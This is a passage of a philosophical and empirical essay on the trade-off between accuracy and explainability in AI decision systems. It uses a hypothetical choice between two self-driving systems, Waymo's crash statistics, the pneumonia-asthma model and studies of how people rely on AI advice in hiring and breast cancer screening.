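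Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque system may already contain a hidden answer to such a question. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation is based on the assumption that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the system rank several treatments so that the doctor and patient can choose. That is sensible in a clinic, but there is no time to offer options when a car is about to hit someone.

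### The double standard

S can't give reasons for its decisions, but perhaps people can't either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds and never mention it. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent that supports it. Young (2022) reports that some psychologists suspect people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

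Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to explanation. They think it should demand from machines what people demand from each other, namely the main reasons for a decision in ordinary terms. If Mary stays at home on Saturday and says she is saving for a house, her friends accept that as an explanation without asking for a record of her brain activity. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less at night would have earned a lower premium. Like Robbins, they hold that the need for an explanation depends on the stakes, not on who or what decides.

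Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Hill rejects the second premise. Human thinking is opaque, but it evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so people have a good idea of what it can lead to. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. They may discriminate in ways that no person would and that nobody thinks to check for. Human drivers fail in familiar ways, such as falling asleep or looking at their phones, whereas Tesla's software slowed down for the full moon. This is a good reason to test S for longer than a new human driver, but it is not a reason to reject S if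 the figure of 40 deaths already includes these strange failures.

As Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One of their reasons comes from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. In ordinary terms, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. That would adequately explain a person's action, but it would not help anyone prevent another crash. Investigators had to know how the system depended on the sensor to do that. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign software much more easily than brains, and so bear more responsibility for how it decides.

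Their other reason is that ordinary explanations may not exist for some systems. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to anything a person would call a belief or a reason. As with other post-hoc explanations, nobody could check whether a translation of that combination into words was faithful. This is a serious problem for Zerilli and colleagues, whose proposal relies on such translations.

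Günther and Kasirzadeh nevertheless treat the stricter standard as a default that other considerations can override, such as the chance of a breakthrough, so someone could accept their arguments and still choose S. The Boeing case shows why investigators should look for a design fault when they can. But they could trace how that system worked, so the case doesn't settle whether to refuse a safer system whose workings they can't trace.

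The larger weakness of the double-standard argument is that it compares machines with people. It can help the council answer residents who would rather keep human drivers, since human drivers can't fully explain themselves either, but it gives no reason to prefer S to E. Hatherley and colleagues make the same point about medicine. They argue that the opacity of doctors and drugs is a reason not to ban opaque systems, but that interpretable systems may still have advantages that make them preferable.

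### Measuring outcomes instead

People usually want explanations for some further purpose, and Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that such purposes can be achieved by other means. A bank that wants to avoid discrimination, for instance, could compare how often it wrongly refuses applicants from different groups. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system works beyond its original setting, or for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

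Taylor gives the most developed version of this argument. She argues that explanations promote transparency, which helps people check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and detect wider harm to society. But an explanation has to be detailed enough to do this. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long record of borrowing. The bank may value such a record as evidence that someone repays debts, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second policy is arguably less fair, and an applicant who is told only that their record was too short can't tell which policy the bank follows.

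To find out, the applicant needs the reason behind the factor, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has reasons. The company using the system has reasons, but often keeps them secret. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist policies in the courts, that is enough to justify a political response, even if nobody has found the source of the harm inside the system.

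Taylor gives examples of bad outcomes but doesn't list what to measure. For S, the council might count deaths and injuries separately for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for richer and poorer districts. Some authorities already audit outcomes. Taylor mentions New York City's law on automated hiring, which relies partly on such audits.

Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging systems by their outcomes can provide what people wanted from explanations. It seems to work best for fairness between groups and for harm to society, because both show up in statistics. It works much less well for autonomy. An applicant refused by a bank might learn that it turns down 12 per cent of applicants and treats every group alike. This would reassure the applicant about the bank but would not help them decide whether to pay off a debt, wait a year or apply elsewhere. Taylor's proposal is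 therefore a good way to supervise a system, but it does not adequately replace an explanation for the person who asked for one.

### When doctors prefer a system they can understand

Hatherley and colleagues challenge the case for accuracy on its own terms, by asking which system would be better for patients. They argue that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if someone interprets it correctly and acts on it. They do not want to ban opaque systems.

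Some doctors want a system for purposes that do not require the highest accuracy. In a study of pathologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some participants expected the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. For that job, knowing why the system picked an area may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

Doctors may also ignore a system they don't understand. Researchers have found that experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially when the algorithm seems opaque. In a hypothetical case, an opaque system detects 95 of 100 tumours and an interpretable one detects 90. If doctors act on 80 per cent of the opaque system's correct warnings and 90 per cent of the interpretable system's, they treat more tumours with the less accurate system, 81 compared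 with 76.

Hatherley and colleagues think that this could justify building interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice. That is reasonable if the preference is hard to change. But if training would persuade doctors to trust a system that deserves it, hospitals should try training before they give up the extra accuracy. The objection is weaker against S, because a self-driving car brakes without needing an expert to accept its decision. It would apply if residents refused to ride in cars that nobody could explain and kept driving themselves.

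### What the arguments assume

The two cure rates are given in Hinton's question, as are the deaths in the two-car example, but a real hospital or council has to find these numbers out. London accepts this, and wants developers to test medical AI against standard care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, then to restrict each system to the tasks it has passed. Even for a well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, London recommends testing more carefully what the data can support, rather than requiring interpretability. London's argument therefore favours opaque systems that have been through such trials, but gives little support to those with only a good score on past data.

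The gain also has to last once people start using the system. It might not last in the cases of the closed factory and the doctors who ignore warnings. Buijsman also challenges the assumption that it will, objecting that opaque systems often do worse in practice than would be expected from their accuracy.

Finally, a total can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose 20 of the 100 people whom human drivers kill each year are cyclists, while 25 of the 40 whom S would kill are cyclists. The city would be much safer overall, but five more cyclists would die each year. If only the total counts, the avoidable-harm argument supports S just as strongly as before. Taylor's approach would at least reveal the problem, provided that the council counted cyclists separately.

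## How can we know that an unexplained system is safer?

The council needs evidence for its forecasts of 60 deaths for E and 40 for S. Engineers could partly predict E's behaviour from its design, but for S they have to rely mainly on its record. A record is a good guide to frequent harms, but deaths are so rare per mile that people may learn little about them even from years of driving.

### How much driving is enough?

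Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. Suppose that cars running S have driven n miles and killed nobody. They may be safe, or they may have been lucky. If S really causes r deaths per mile, and each death is independent of the others, then:

chance of no deaths in n miles = (1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce a record this good less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/n. To bring this bound down to the human rate, S would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the same figure in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at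 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a system twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none.

Showing that S is safer than E is harder still. At the American death rate, a city with 100 deaths a year has about 9 billion miles of driving. If the council ran the whole city on E for one year and on S for another, chance would typically shift the difference between the two totals by about 10 deaths (the square root of 60 + 40). A true difference of 20 would therefore have only about an even chance of being statistically significant. The council would probably learn that both systems were safer than people well before it learned which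 was better.

The calculation also assumes that deaths are independent, which is less likely to be true of software than of human drivers. If one person misjudges a bend, other drivers are no more likely to do the same. But every car running S shares its faults, so a single fault could cause many crashes on the first day of snow, and a clean record from the summer would not rule this out.

Researchers partly solve the problem by counting injuries and airbag deployments, which happen far more often than deaths. They then have to assume that a system that prevents these lesser harms also prevents deaths.

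### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the best record of this kind. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the company must file with the federal government, and its data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. It compares crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

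The two sources cover different crashes, because companies have to report even minor contact while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

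Kusano and colleagues found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer such crashes with injuries than human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true reductions reasonably compatible with the data) of 87 to 99 per cent. For junction crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 91 per cent, with an interval of 76 to 98. Waymo's overall rate of crashes with serious injuries was also significantly lower, and none of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

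The later figures are similar. Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. Its next release covers 271.3 million miles in five urban areas to the end of June, and reports 95 per cent fewer of these crashes, 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

The 95 per cent figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky to have so few, the true reduction is at least 85 per cent by a rough calculation. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes only in the figure for all injuries, and without the correction that reduction would still be about three-quarters.

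The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that met this test than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. This method depends on judgement, but its weaknesses differ from those of Waymo's method, so the agreement between their results makes a large error less likely.

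### What the record leaves open

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. In the places that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than the 1.09 figure because it counts every vehicle involved and leaves out freeways.) At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

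At least one person has since died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove away. Waymo includes such a crash in its own cars' crash figures, although few people would blame the car in front.

Software updates create another gap. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. Its record therefore covers a series of systems, not just the one now on the road. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a new version would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, and might be out of date by then. Before releasing a version, the company relies on tests and on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses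 no unreasonable risk. Even someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has to judge a new version partly by how its makers developed and tested it.

The same problem arises when a company enters a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 on average over that distance, with a 30 per cent chance of having none. The Los Angeles result is much more informative, because the cars had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about ten. The figures cover only surface streets, in cities with little snow. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies' cars.

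People also disagree about the benchmark, the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted and often has an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing such drivers with new, sensor-equipped vehicles mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo provides some evidence against this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

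There are no comparable figures for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The average driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced its current traffic, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi, or for a council that could install E.

Waymo's cars fall somewhere between E and S, because their software is only partly opaque. In late 2025 the company described software built around a large neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The network also produces some results that people can read, such as the objects it has detected, and a separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it. Engineers could therefore probably tell what a car had detected before a crash, but not always why. Waymo's record is strong evidence that such a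 car can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but nobody has tested a more explicable car on the same scale, so we can't conclude that one would do worse.

### The pneumonia model

Waymo's figures come from cars that were making the decisions. Developers of medical systems often have only a score on past records, which is much weaker evidence. The best-known example is a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network scored 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5, while logistic regression, which is easier to read, scored 0.77.

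The researchers nevertheless decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. They had used the same data to train another program that produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would send patients with asthma home. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and feared that it had learned others that nobody had noticed.

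Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20 per cent die when they don't, while 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk will do well on past records, because those patients got intensive care and 5 per cent of them died. Testing it on a million more records from the same hospitals would only confirm the figure. The mistake would appear once doctors relied on the prediction, stopped giving asthma patients intensive care, and saw their death rate rise to 20 per cent.

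London replies that the model correctly estimated the risk of death under normal care, which really was lower for asthma patients. A hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more help than they usually got. But deciding whom to send home requires predicting what would happen if the care changed. London adds that other patients' results also reflected their treatment, so correcting the figure for asthma alone would not have made the model suitable for that decision. With detailed records of who received which treatment, even a simple system could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

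This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a readable model is automatically safe, because a doctor who had never heard of the asthma problem might read the rule and believe it. But it understates what the researchers gained by reading the rules. They found the problem without putting patients at risk. A trial in which the model decided whom to send home could also have exposed it, but patients might have died. Seeing a strange rule also makes it easier to suspect that treatment is distorting the results, and someone has to suspect that to know which treatment records to collect.

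The case is also weaker evidence for a trade-off than the scores from the 1990s suggest. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues used pneumonia data to test an additive model whose curves doctors could read and correct. It scored about 0.86, slightly higher than the opaque methods they compared it with.

### What recorded outcomes cannot reveal

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a general argument for why more records would not have helped. Let o stand for everything people have recorded, including outcomes, and z for something they have not observed, such as the mechanism that produced those outcomes. A complete account of the situation has two parts:

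p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is the pattern in the records, and q(z | o) is a theory of how the hidden mechanism relates to them. Summing p(o, z) over all possible mechanisms gives p(o), whatever q is. Two theories can therefore give completely different accounts of the mechanism and still fit the records equally well. More records of the same kind improve the estimate of p(o) but do not help in choosing between the theories.

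Disease counts work the same way. If a city records 1,000 cases, it may have had 2,000 infections and detected half of them, or 10,000 and detected a tenth. The city could find out which by testing a random sample of residents, but not by counting cases for longer. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a claim about something hidden must either justify the assumptions behind it or find a different kind of evidence.

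They are mainly concerned with claims about people, such as an employer's inference that an applicant lacks diligence because a model predicts an early resignation. But the argument also applies to cars. Suppose almost every cyclist in the city wears a bright jacket. The crash record would be equally good whether S recognised cyclists by their shape or by their jackets, so nobody could tell from it what would happen to a cyclist in a dark coat.

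Outcome evidence can still be useful even if this argument is right. Mukundan and colleagues accept that people can sometimes establish a forecast without establishing the explanation for it. If cyclists go on wearing bright jackets, the council can forecast S's crashes without knowing how S detects cyclists. But it can't tell which changes in the city would make the forecast fail. Engineers can partly fill this gap by experiment. For example, they could put dummies in dark coats on a test track and see whether the car stops. This would provide a new kind of evidence without requiring anyone to understand the network, but someone would first have to think that jackets might matter.

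### Three grounds for confidence

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes three broad ways to justify relying on an AI system, each suited to different problems. People can ask for explanations of its decisions, measure its overall results, or prove mathematically that it will behave in a certain way.

| Ground for confidence | Works well when | Works badly when |
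|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The aim is only partly defined, or the inputs may be wrong | The stakes are too low to justify the cost, or someone asks about a factor that the designers did not plan for |
| Statistical evidence | People can define the outcomes fully and can wait for some bad ones to happen | Nobody can fully define the aim in advance |
| Theoretical guarantee | People can state both the problem and the solution in exact terms | They can't, which is true of most real problems |

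Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as an account of how far a particular input influenced a decision. They argue that people can often get one without looking inside the system, by changing one input and running the decision again, as in the kidney example. This works well for a loan application with a box for each fact. It is much harder with images, because an investigator who wants to know whether a face-recognition system depends on gender needs a second face that differs only in gender. The system must also have stored the original inputs, which designers have to plan for in advance.

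Road deaths suit statistical evidence because everyone agrees on what counts as a death, but the council would have to wait for people to die to collect it. Statistical evidence also can't establish who was to blame for a particular crash. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this matters less under strict liability, a legal rule that makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it wasn't careless. They suggest that if a system makes fewer errors without explanations, it may be enough to monitor whether those errors fall on protected groups or repeatedly on the same person.

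The statistical case is weaker for a system that sets prison sentences. Researchers can count how many people offend again after release, but a sentence should also be proportionate to the crime, and people disagree about how to measure that. A system could therefore do well on every available statistic and still give unjust sentences. An explanation of how it decides may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

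A theoretical guarantee would be better than the other two grounds, because it would cover situations that have never occurred. People already rely on such proofs for encryption. In a self-driving car, engineers might prove that the software never sets a target speed above the limit stored in its map. They can't yet prove that the car will never hit a pedestrian, because nobody can state exactly which patterns of pixels show one.

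## Does the safer system still do better once people work with it?

A car running system S would drive itself, so its crash record would reflect the system's own decisions. Most opaque systems that help with serious decisions instead give a recommendation to a doctor, recruiter or official, who then decides. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require this kind of human oversight for high-risk uses. Buijsman argues that this weakens the case for opaque systems even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because the final decision may be more or less accurate than the system's recommendation.

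The argument is that people who don't know why a system recommends something tend to rely on it too little or too much, and that they find it harder to contest and correct a mistake when nobody can explain why the system made it. If these effects are large enough, the less accurate system can do better in practice, as in the hypothetical case of the doctors who ignored warnings about tumours.

### When people ignore good advice

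Buijsman's first example comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, in which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Everyone earned a small bonus for correct answers.

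The AI was 86 per cent accurate on reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately picked reviews so that it was right on only half of them, to test whether people could tell good advice from bad. The people who saw only the AI's answers were right 55.5 per cent of the time before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it. Following the AI every time would have scored 50 per cent. The design of the experiment therefore doesn't support Buijsman's conclusion that people failed to benefit from a much more accurate system because they usually kept their own answers.

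The experiment is better evidence of a different problem, that people could hardly tell good advice from bad. They kept their own answer 71.9 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 70.4 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

This would be costly with an accurate system. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if:

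AI mistakes the person corrects > correct AI answers the person rejects

On 1,000 ordinary reviews, the AI alone would get 860 right and people alone would get 555 right. If people working with the AI behaved the same way on these reviews, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would correct about 56 of its mistakes but reject about 270 of its correct answers. That would leave about 646 right, which is more than people would get alone but far fewer than the AI would.

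The highlighted words helped a little. People who saw them accepted correct advice 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for people who didn't, and the two groups were about equally good at rejecting wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after the advice for those who saw the highlighted words and fell by 1.6 points for the others. In the example of 1,000 reviews, people who saw the highlighted words would get about 680 right.

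People also adjust surprisingly little to a system's stated accuracy. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

### When people stop checking

People can also trust a system so much that they stop looking for its mistakes. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and choose whom to interview for a job that required mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' choices against real scores. Some recruiters had no assistant, and the others had one that was 75 per cent, 85 per cent or almost always accurate. Dell'Acqua told those with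 an assistant which kind they had and let them practise with it. The results below are for the 32 applications after the practice round.

| Assistant | Assistant's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

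Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. A recruiter can make an effort and find the right answer, or follow the assistant without effort. Suppose the recruiter will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of being wrong to avoid the effort. The recruiter will then check only when the assistant's advice has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. With a more accurate assistant this happens less often, so the recruiter checks less and misses some of the mistakes that remain.

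The evidence that the stronger assistant led to worse decisions is weak. Recruiters did better with either assistant than with none, and the gap of one percentage point between the two assistants could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was still borderline. The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger.

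In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economics blogger Jason Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. He points out that recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate assistant were right only about 74 per cent of the time, and would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time. Even those with the near-perfect assistant overruled it often enough to get about 15 per cent of their decisions wrong. On outcomes alone, this is a better argument for removing the recruiter than for making the assistant's recommendations explicable.

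Collins's solution works only while the assistant stays accurate. In 2024, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola tested what happens when it doesn't. As Buijsman describes it, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so when its answers became less accurate. The people who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst after its accuracy fell. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) adds that coming to rely on the chatbot made people less able to spot even obvious errors.

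This is the best support for Buijsman's first step, because real systems get worse, as the cancer system did after the local factory closed. But an explanation of a puzzle is an argument for the answer, and readers can check that argument without knowing how the chatbot produced it. The experiment therefore supports giving people reasons they can check, which an opaque system can sometimes do. It doesn't show that people need to understand the system itself.

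### Whether explanations help

In most experiments, explanations have made little difference. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a large meta-analysis in which giving people an explanation along with the AI's advice did not significantly improve their decisions. They also give a theoretical reason not to expect too much. A method that explains an output usually works from the facts of the case, x, and the system's prediction, ŷ. Its explanation therefore contains no information that was not already in x and ŷ, and for a perfect reasoner:

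best expected result with x, ŷ and the explanation = best expected result with x and ŷ

Real people are not perfect reasoners, so an explanation can still help them use information they already have, for example by drawing a doctor's attention to an overlooked shadow on an X-ray. But many explanations don't help in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and found that telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than showing them heatmaps of the text. The accuracy figure gave them some information about when to trust the AI rather than themselves, which the heatmaps did not.

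Explanations in ordinary language have a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), these explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at telling right advice from wrong. In one of the comparisons, people overruled wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on the incorrect ones.

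Buijsman replies that the explanations in many of these experiments were poor ones, since people who saw them didn't understand the system any better and couldn't predict its outputs on new cases. That is plausible, but it means the benefits of good explanations are mostly predicted, not yet shown. Buijsman's best evidence for them is a few studies in which researchers designed explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. Spatola reports a similar finding from Stanford, that explanations help when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make that effort.

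### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence against Buijsman's first step comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is standard practice in Sweden.

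In the other group, a neural network first estimated the risk that each examination showed cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination. It also supported their decisions as they read, but it did not replace them.

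Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct negative result, so the improvement did not come from more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

The benefit to patients is less certain than these figures suggest. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but HealthDay (2026) reports that cancers discovered between screenings fell by only 0.21 per 1,000 (from 1.76 to 1.55), which was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding them sooner could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on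 cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Even so, the trial shows that people can work well with an opaque system. This is probably because radiologists can check a warning by looking at the image, so they need to know where to look more than why the network raised its risk score. A recruiter who reads that an applicant is probably weak at mathematics has nothing similar to check. Breast screening may be an unusually favourable case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points out something that a doctor can then examine.

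### Contesting and correcting mistakes

Buijsman's second step concerns contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Whatever a bank or hospital may owe these people, their challenges also help find errors.

People can find some errors without an explanation. If a bank refuses a loan because it has the wrong income on file, the applicant only has to see the data to correct it. But if the bank has the right facts and its system treats a year of parental leave as unemployment, the applicant can't object without knowing that the leave counted against them. Henin and Le Métayer have suggested letting people propose a different rule and testing it against the system's. Buijsman answers that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system draws the line, so it would be hard to say how the proposed rule differs or why it is better.

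Appeals could in principle reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants and an explicable one wrongly refuses 100. If appeals correct 10 per cent of the opaque system's mistakes and 40 per cent of the explicable system's, 72 wrongful refusals remain under the opaque system and 60 under the explicable one. But Buijsman gives no such measurements, so the evidence for this step is weaker than for the first.

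The argument also applies to fewer errors. A refused borrower can complain, but a patient whose cancer the system missed doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A bank could also have an employee decide each appeal afresh, without seeing the system's output. That would correct individual mistakes without explaining them, although the system would keep making similar ones until its developers noticed a pattern in the appeals. Buijsman accepts that developers can diagnose some faults from such patterns, and that even when they know the cause, they often can't do much more than retrain the system. The argument is strongest for subtle errors in reasoning that leave no obvious pattern.

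### Giving opaque AI a different role

Buijsman does not conclude that people should stop using opaque AI for serious decisions. They need to be able to explain the decision, not the system, so they can use opaque AI as long as its output is not too close to the decision itself. Buijsman gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis by the test results.
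- **Insurance claims.** A system pays the claims that it scores highly. The rest go to employees, who decide without AI assistance and can explain every refusal.
- **Breast screening.** In another Swedish study, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists. It read the images independently of the other, and either could flag a patient for further assessment.

Some evidence suggests that keeping the human and AI judgements separate works. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that combining independent human and AI judgements improved accuracy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the breast screening study, one radiologist and the AI together found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. But the AI alone found only 2 per cent fewer than the two radiologists, so adding the radiologist increased detection only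 slightly.

The proposal mostly moves opacity to an earlier stage rather than removing it. If the sepsis system never suggests the test that would have revealed the disease, the doctor can fully explain a wrong diagnosis. The insurance system could also treat people unequally without refusing anyone itself. Suppose it automatically pays 90 per cent of claims from one district and 60 per cent of equally good claims from another, and employees refuse a fifth of the rest. They would refuse 2 per cent of all claims from the first district and 8 per cent from the second. They could explain every refusal but not the difference between the districts.

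Keeping the decision with a person can also reduce accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were much less accurate alone than the stronger assistant, so an employer who wanted a recruiter to make and explain every choice independently would have to accept many more mistakes. The proposal works best when the person is good at making the final decision and the AI is good at an earlier step.

### Driving

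A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second. If a cyclist swerves in front of it, a person has no time to read a list of suggestions and then decide whether to brake. The car also can't handle the easy moments itself and pass the hard ones to a human, as the insurance system does, because the hard ones are often over within a second or two.

Buijsman's first step does apply to cars that need a human supervisor. Dell'Acqua mentions drivers who stop paying attention because the software usually drives so well, and an American investigation into crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, some of them fatal. A council should therefore accept a figure for such a car only if it comes from trials with ordinary drivers behind the wheel. But S has no supervisor, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance gives the council a reason to choose E.

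The second step still applies in part, because E's explanations could help engineers prevent later crashes. The council would have to judge whether this would prevent enough crashes to make up for E's 20 extra deaths a year.

A limited version of Buijsman's proposal is also possible, because people have time to make some decisions about driving themselves. They can decide which streets S may use, how fast it may go near a school and when to stop the service for snow, and they can explain those decisions to anyone who asks. After a crash, the council could say why it had allowed S to drive at that speed on that street, but not why the car failed to stop.

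## What do people lose when a decision about them cannot be explained?

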